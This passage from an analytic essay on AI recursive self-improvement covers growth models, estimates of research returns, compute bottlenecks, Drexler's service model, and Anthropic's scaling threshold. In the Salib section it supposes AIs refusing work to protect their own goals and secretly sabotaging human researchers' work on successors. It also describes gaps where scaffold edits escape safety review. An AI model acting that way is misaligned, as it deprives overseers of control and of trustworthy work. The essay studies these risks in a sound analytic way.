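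The fair comparison, however, is between the collective and human organisations. A large company already outperforms the best living chemist, and nobody calls it superhuman. A collective that outperformed such organisations across most intellectual tasks would deserve to be called superhuman, regardless of how capable each member was. It might still not meet Genewein and colleagues' definition, which requires the work to be done in a tenth of the time. In a field where half the time is spent waiting, faster thinking alone could not meet that requirement.

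A collective like this might also get a superhuman amount done without having deeper ideas than people have. The Foresight Institute essay imagines a robot whose brain consists of 100,000 first-rate human equivalents, each running 100 times as fast as a person. It calls this robot "hyperhuman", but argues that those same people could have understood anything the robot understands, given enough centuries. This limit would be hard to notice from outside, because no one now alive could otherwise reach a discovery that is centuries away.

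The limit matters more if some ideas require an exceptional mind. Hall mentions the common belief that Newton and Einstein saw things ordinary people never could, however long they took. If that is true, a million competent physicists might never produce general relativity, and more copies would not help. Human scientists vary, so a large community of them has a fair chance of including an Einstein, while a million copies of one competent physicist might not.

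## Would the gains compound or fade?

A near-human system that finds one improvement may not find a second. Perhaps it fixed the only obvious fault in its scaffold, and everything left is too hard for it. It can get far on its own only if its improvements help it find more.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, offers a test of whether gains compound. A system has positive "recursive gain" if it helps build a new version that needs less work for a similar improvement, or that gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from each successor to the next. Suppose the accounting system uses 100 hours of computing on a change that raises its score from 30 problems to 33, and that three more problems would be a comparable improvement. If the new version needs 80 hours to reach 36, the recursive gain was positive. If it needs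 300 hours, the system is still improving, but a comparable improvement takes three times as much computing.

The pace of progress over time is a poor guide to recursive gain. Sunehag points out that progress can speed up even while comparable advances take more and more work, as long as the supply of work grows faster still. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, counted 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, over five times as many as in September 2025, and some of that code helps to train new models. So METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before does not by itself establish recursive gain.

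### A simple growth model

A short calculation shows when this kind of feedback speeds up progress. Let K be the total research effort so far, and let S be the software level, meaning how much research the AI can do per month on a fixed set of computers. Assume that S is proportional to K^r, where r measures the returns to research. Each time K doubles, S doubles r times, so the software becomes four times as good if r = 2, but only 1.41 times as good if r = 0.5. Assume also that AI does all the research, so effort per month is proportional to S.

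For S to double, K must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the doubling before it. But the AI now works twice as fast, so the doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long.

| r | Effort, compared with the previous doubling | Time, compared with the previous doubling | Time for five doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
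| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 17 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 15.5 years |

With r = 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings takes at most about 3.4 times as long as the first. If the first takes six months, the software level becomes infinite in less than two years. That is impossible, so something the model leaves out must slow growth before then. With r = 1, growth is exponential. With r = 0.5, there is no explosion, and the software level rises by the same amount every six months.

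Ideas get harder to find in every row of the table. Even with r = 2, each doubling takes 41 percent more research than the last, but the AI's research capacity grows faster than the difficulty. If we count work as computing time on fixed hardware, the model passes Sunehag's test exactly when r is greater than 1.

### Is r greater than 1?

When software and research inputs have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by that of research inputs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take both to have tripled each year, so r is 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses yearly growth of about 2.5 times in efficiency and 2.4 times in staff, and gets an r of 1.07.

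Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put r between 1 and 4 in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later gave a central estimate of 1.2. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in 2024, and Ho and Whitfill looked at several kinds of AI in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025).

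| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

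Most of these ranges include values on both sides of 1, so they allow either acceleration or slowing. They also rest on weak data. Ho and Whitfill warn that the available measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. Staff counts, for instance, often include people who do no research. Estimates of how fast efficiency grows also vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from 1.5 times a year, for the early training of small models, to 10 times a year, for the whole process of making a model. If research inputs triple each year, these figures imply values of r from about 0.4 to 2.1.

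Tadepalli's deeper objection to using a single number is that the simple model lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of computing yields on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Acceleration requires both to grow fast enough, because the tasks that still need people would slow research down if only efficiency improved, and the same computing would be spread across more tasks if only capability did.

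Tadepalli estimates capability growth using METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli also estimates how research work divides into short and long tasks, which implies that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, well above 1, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle.

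Tadepalli then drew random values for all the uncertain inputs 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli points out that the inputs are too uncertain for this figure to be treated as the probability of an intelligence explosion. Better data on efficiency alone would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the result.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the research. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By their calculation, acceleration would sustain itself if each point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Over roughly the time between those two releases, Anthropic's engineers came to report that AI made them four times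 as productive. That is about 9 percent per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high, so the true value was probably further below the threshold, but they also think it is rising. Anthropic has released stronger models since they published this in September 2026.

### Can better thinking replace more computing?

AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as for thinking, and thinking faster does not give an AI more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examine how much this matters. If good judgement lets researchers learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, thinking can substitute for computing power, and r above 1 is enough for acceleration. If every promising idea eventually needs a large test, research can go no faster than the tests allow. An intelligence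 explosion would then be possible only if a fixed number of human researchers would make ever faster progress without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period in which computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. The companies responded by using far more computing per employee. On average, a 1 percent change in the relative price went with a change of about 2.6 percent in computing per employee, which suggests that computing and employees' thinking can easily replace each other. But leading models also grew enormously in those years, and so did the cost of an experiment at close to full scale. When Whitfill and Wu counted large experiments instead of raw computing, the estimate fell from 2.6 to −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean that thinking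 cannot replace experiments at all.

So the same data support opposite answers, and the study has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used about nine times as much computing as its final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would do no harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, the result for large experiments could be badly wrong.

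In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's results with less than half the computing. This is a little evidence that better judgement can replace some experiments, at least when each fits on a single chip. Nobody has run a similar comparison on the largest models, where the bottleneck would matter most. Tadepalli's calculation leaves out experimental computing, so its figure of 49 percent may be too optimistic.

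However, computing power can also grow, because better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could sustain acceleration even when the software loop is too weak to do so alone. It would be slower because chips and data centres take time to build.

### Delays between gains

The simple model also assumes that every gain is useful immediately. But a better training method doesn't speed up research until somebody has trained, tested and released a model that uses it. With r = 2 and a first doubling of six months, the tenth doubling would take about eight days, which is far too short to train, test and release a new model.

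Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this delay. The model compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder:

R = χa / σ.

Here *a* is how much a small gain in ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, approval and release, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small gain leads to larger gains in later development cycles if R is greater than 1, much as an infection spreads when each patient infects more than one other person, and its effects die away if R is less than 1.

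When R is above 1, the length of the cycle limits how fast the gains can grow. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of a small extra gain can grow by at most 50 percent every six months, however many researchers and AI agents a company adds. To go faster, the company has to shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback.

A large research effort can produce rapid progress even when R is below 1. R can rise above 1 before anyone notices a change of pace, and it can fall again. In one version of Burtsev's model, current methods have a limit, and progress gets harder as the system approaches it. If R starts at 2.5 and the strength of the feedback doesn't change, R falls to 1 when the system is 60 percent of the way to the limit. The gains grow strongly until then and fade afterwards. A new method could raise the limit and start the process again.

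### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad questions whether acceleration could last. Thorstad argues that it is extraordinary to claim machines will come to exceed people by as much as people exceed mice, and that this claim needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often slows down. One famous model projected in 1960 that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth has been slowing for decades.

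This is a good reason not to extend the table's r = 2 row very far, though AI would need a much smaller improvement to surpass the best people.

Thorstad's other objections concern what would slow the growth. Good ideas become harder to find, and using machines as researchers doesn't change that, because the difficulty lies in the problem. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving at the usual rate only because companies spent far more on research. The growth model allows for this rising difficulty. Progress can still accelerate in the model because better software supplies more research, whereas chip companies had to pay for extra researchers. The disagreement is therefore about the size of r, which the evidence does not settle. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper that Davidson co-wrote in response to recent sceptics,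 argues on philosophical and empirical grounds that people should take the possibility of such acceleration more seriously.

Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. If a researcher spends a tenth of a project waiting for experiments, speeding up everything else makes the project at most ten times as fast. Researchers can work on the slow tenth once it becomes the main obstacle, but Thorstad's argument requires only one obstacle that they can't overcome. Bottlenecks therefore make growth by many orders of magnitude doubtful, but they still allow a tenfold improvement, which might be enough to make a near-human system superhuman.

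Physical limits matter most for hardware. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so they cannot keep shrinking for long. Software can improve without smaller transistors, though improving it may require more chips for experiments.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing behind it. Exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasting and the prediction of protein shapes. But this depends on the scale. Every 400 points of chess rating multiply a player's expected odds of beating a given opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad invites defenders to offer a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially, and METR's time horizon is a candidate. It measures only certain kinds of task,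 though, and in the estimate Tadepalli uses, less than half of its growth came from better software and the rest from more computing.

Thorstad's objections to the positive case for an explosion are more persuasive. To support the idea that the ability to design intelligent systems grows in proportion to intelligence, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers suggests that a modest difference between them let Turing design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, and that many people as intelligent as Turing designed nothing of the kind. Nick Bostrom gives more detailed reasons, such as the quick improvements that might follow the first emulation of a human brain. Thorstad accepts that the first few improvements might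 come quickly but sees no reason to expect a long series of them.

### Rearrangement and new parts

These considerations affect changes to the assembled system's arrangement differently from changes to its parts. Changes to the arrangement take effect after a short delay, because the accounting system can test a new prompt within an hour and use it the same day. But these improvements probably run out quickly. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts" for a similar reason. A program that already runs at half its maximum possible speed can only double in speed, no matter how capable the system that rewrites it is.

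Suppose the first round of rearrangement adds five problems to the system's score of 30, and each later round adds half as many as the one before. The score would approach 40 but never reach it. A good accountant solves 47, so the gains would fade before the system reached human level.

Now the builders install a better language model, and the system solves 42 problems with the old scaffold. The new model has different weaknesses, so rearrangement becomes useful again. If the next round adds three problems and each later round adds half as many as the one before, the score approaches 48. The system still passes the accountant, even though its gains have faded twice. Sunehag describes technical progress in general as a series of such S-shaped curves, each slow at first, then fast, then slow again until a new method arrives.

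If another company made the new model without the accounting system's help, this was not recursive self-improvement. If the system had helped train the model, it would have been, but it would have taken months and far more computing. Running extra copies would add research effort, though doubling the number of copies would probably less than double the effort.

The loop could also run through several organisations. Suppose each gain at company A leads to 0.6 of a comparable gain at A and 0.6 at company B, and the same holds for gains at B. Either company's gains would die away on their own, but together the two companies produce 1.2 new gains for each old one. Burtsev shows that a whole field can cross the threshold in this way while no single company does. The accounting system could therefore be part of a compounding process even if its own improvements would never compound by themselves.

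### Fading before or after passing people

If gains fade, the system may still become superhuman. Suppose it needs an eightfold rise in software level, or three doublings, and the first takes six months. With r = 2 it gets there in about 13 months, with r = 1 in 18 months, and with r = 0.5 in three and a half years. Even the slowest would be fast compared with most technologies. The eightfold figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much better the software would have to be. Better software might also yield more copies of a competent system without producing a brilliant one.

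A system stops short of human level only if it meets a limit there. The limit might be a frozen model, a shortage of experiments, or the lack of a good test for further improvements. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A near-human system might need to go no further than that to surpass the best people.

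AI would also keep improving for a time even if it contributed little to research itself. Genewein and colleagues estimate that cheaper hardware, larger investments and better algorithms together multiply the effective computing available to AI by about ten each year, with the first two accounting for nearly a factor of four. Those two depend on money and manufacturing, so they could continue for some years whatever the value of r.

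Forecasts of a sharp acceleration vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 study in which experts gave a median 20 percent chance, and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) an 8 percent chance, that effective computing would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to build its own successor unaided. These are different events, since a system that could build its successor might not speed progress up threefold. AI could also surpass the best people without such an acceleration.

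## If the system cannot improve itself, is the danger smaller?

If the system can't improve itself, there is much less risk of one kind of catastrophe, in which a single machine keeps rewriting itself and pulls ahead before anyone can respond. Somebody else has to make each improvement, and that person knows when the system changed, can test the new version before using it, and can decide not to use it. A system that edits its own code might become more capable without anybody noticing.

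People and other AIs can still improve a system that cannot improve itself, as the accounting system's builders do when they install a better language model. Many dangers depend on what a system can do and what people let it control, regardless of who made it more capable.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes four ways in which AI might start a catastrophe. A system might pursue goals that nobody intended, people might use it to do harm, an organisation might deploy it carelessly, or competition might push companies into deploying it too soon. None of these requires self-improvement, and misuse can begin with a system that works exactly as its makers intended. The paper also compares the capability of AI with people's capacity to control it:

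G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

The gap G widens whenever capability grows faster than control, whether the machine rewrites itself or engineers improve it. The formula only helps organise the question, since nobody has a common unit for capability and control, and a widening gap can be harmless if the safeguards had a wide margin to begin with. Slower growth leaves more time to improve the safeguards, but the pace depends on AI research as a whole, and one system's inability to improve itself may hardly affect that pace.

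### Improvement without a "self"

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that an intelligence explosion doesn't need an agent that transforms itself. AI research consists of many tasks, and developers can automate them one after another. AI technology as a whole would then improve recursively. AI agents would be among its products, but progress need not depend on them.

A company might use four AI tools: one to collect training examples, one to suggest training methods, one to run experiments and one to test the results. Together they produce a better language model, which engineers then install in all four tools. Each round of improvement speeds up the next, even though no tool has changed its own code. METR's evidence about Anthropic fits this picture better than it fits a single system rewriting itself.

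If Drexler is right, proving that the accounting system can't improve itself would do little to help us predict how capable it will be in five years.

Drexler also thinks this route can be safer. Developers can give each tool a limited task, restrict its information and resources, and have some tools check others. People can guide and monitor the research from outside the central loop, so human oversight need not slow it much. Agents that modify themselves extensively would become easier to build but less useful, and would probably appear in a world that already had superintelligent services to help deal with them.

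The main objection to relying on Drexler's model is that nothing makes developers follow it. Drexler presents it as partly a description of AI development and partly a recommendation, and acknowledges that the same services could help people build dangerous general agents or empower people with bad intentions. Drexler also calls for more research on how to keep a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent. Developers have since built many general agents, including some, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, designed specifically to modify themselves. Drexler makes a good case that recursive improvement doesn't need a self-transforming agent, but it is much less clear that people will choose to do without one.

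### Would a system want a more capable successor?

Even a system that could improve itself might choose not to. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, assumes the ability and argues that a more capable successor could threaten the original system for the same reasons that superhuman AI could threaten people. This is a reply to the usual argument that a capable AI would try to become more capable because ability helps with almost any goal.

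Suppose an AI learns to make paper clips by bending wire. Its training rewarded it for paper clips, but it may have come to value the bending itself. It then trains a successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips in moulds is faster, and comes to value casting. By the original's standards, the successor is wasting metal, and the successor may want to get rid of the original because they compete for that metal.

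Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and have seen simple cases. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI had to collect keys and use them to open chests. It earned rewards only for opening chests, but there were never enough keys in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

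Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger of a successor, building one, and aligning one (making sure it shares the original's goals). The AI pauses in the three of the six possible orders where it can recognise the danger before it can align a successor. Salib thinks recognising the danger is easiest, since ordinary filmgoers can do it, and alignment is hardest, since nobody has managed it, and therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human level, at least if the AIs get to decide.

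Current systems show little sign of such reluctance. Salib reports that GPT-4 could already explain the danger, including the danger that one AI might pose to another, yet much more capable models now do much of the work of building their successors. Evidently, a system that recognises the danger must also have goals it would protect and be prepared to refuse work to protect them. Salib excludes tools that have no model of their own goals, while warning that people could use such tools to improve AI. This restriction is reasonable, but the argument may then not apply to an assembled system that edits its code simply because its instructions tell it to.

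The argument is also stronger for some changes than for others. Retraining could alter a system's goals, and exact copies might become competitors if each wants to do the task itself. But Salib concedes that moving to faster hardware is relatively low-risk. A better search tool looks even safer from the system's point of view, since it doesn't change the frozen model or any goals in its weights. Rewriting the main prompt is riskier, because the prompt also affects what the system tries to do. A system that shared Salib's worry might therefore refuse to train a new model but still improve its scaffold.

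Finally, people may build the successor anyway. Salib accepts that they could, perhaps by letting millions of human-level copies work together, but suggests that AIs might then cooperate to hold back human researchers, even by sabotaging their work. AIs that secretly sabotage their developers' research are already out of control, so this isn't reassuring. The argument gives some reason to expect AIs with stable goals of their own to be reluctant to improve themselves, but no reason to think that a near-human system couldn't do it.

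### What Anthropic's threshold measures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated research. Anthropic is concerned that faster AI research could bring many other dangers forward at once, such as AI that can develop weapons. The company considers the threshold met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
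- It observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Twice the pace means two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold a year. At twice the pace, it would grow 81-fold.

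Neither case requires an AI to modify itself. A company could meet the threshold with thousands of employees using AI as a research assistant, so the policy covers the distributed improvement that Drexler describes.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day before the filing, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

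The judgement had been close for months. In August, Anthropic reported that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR researcher Cotra concluded in early November, from public evidence alone, that Anthropic had crossed it. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. The threshold is an early warning, and a company can cross it before any of its models is very dangerous.

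Anthropic has a good reason to count expectations, because test scores reflect research that has already happened. The company admitted in its filing that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check forecasts they can't see, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material Anthropic redacted.

Anthropic has not committed to pausing if the threshold is crossed. It plans to record all its critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and reports on this work for outside review. It recommends stricter standards for the whole industry, such as that developers should make a strong case that even a malicious insider with full access could not get significant help in causing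 a catastrophe. But it won't promise to meet these standards alone, arguing that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace of development.

Competition also gives the company a reason to keep going. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the original filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company in that position will use whatever method of improvement works, so if its models are poor at improving themselves, its engineers will improve them.

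### Changes between assessments

Leading developers already test their models with good scaffolds, but Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out a gap in policies like this one. They argue that training is the main trigger for a new assessment. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, calls for one after a post-training run, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. If a system improves by rewriting its tools while its weights stay the same, no training run takes place, and the gain may go unexamined.

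Anthropic's current policy depends only partly on training. It requires a risk report every three to six months, whether or not the company has trained anything. But the extra analyses it requires between reports are for new models that are significantly more capable or riskier than earlier ones. A new scaffold around an old model could therefore go months without a review. The system could improve substantially in that time, since the Darwin Gödel Machine made its large gains in about two weeks.

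OpenAI's framework comes closer to closing the gap. It also covers agentic systems, including important ones used only inside the company, if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may later do, because scaffolds keep improving. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues consider the framework a partial solution, because someone at the company has to decide that the increase in capability is substantial.

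They recommend tracking whether a system is expanding its own scaffold as well as whether its weights have changed. This would produce some false alarms, since many new tools add little. They designed an experiment to test the idea but have not yet run it. Fully reviewing every edit would be impractical for a system that edits its own prompts every hour, but a company could rerun a short set of tests after major changes, such as a new tool that the system keeps for later jobs. That seems a small burden compared with missing a large gain for several months.

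### A system that others can copy

A company that reached near-human ability with a secret training method might keep its lead for a while. If it got there by connecting well-known components, a competent team that learned how they were connected could probably build something similar. The language model would be the hardest component to obtain, so Anthropic's emphasis on protecting weights from theft makes sense, but this does little to protect the scaffold, which is ordinary software that other programmers can reproduce. A company that rents out its model can cut off a customer it considers dangerous, but nobody can take back downloaded copies of a model with public weights.

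Easy copying makes it less likely that one project will dominate everyone else, the scenario Hanson doubted, but it also means that more people have to be careful. Suppose each operator independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident that year is about 10 percent with ten operators and about 63 percent with a hundred. Real operators wouldn't be independent, especially if they all used the same model. Serious accidents might then happen in fewer years, but a shared fault could cause many at once. Most operators also wouldn't have the money or access to cause a global catastrophe, and some would use their systems to defend against the others.

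Wide copying is a problem for policies that one company writes for itself. Anthropic suggests that independent bodies decide which leading developers must show that their systems are safe, and that these bodies spare smaller developers unnecessary work. That is sensible as long as small teams can't build anything very dangerous, but this is harder to assume if they can assemble a near-human system from parts that anyone can rent or download.
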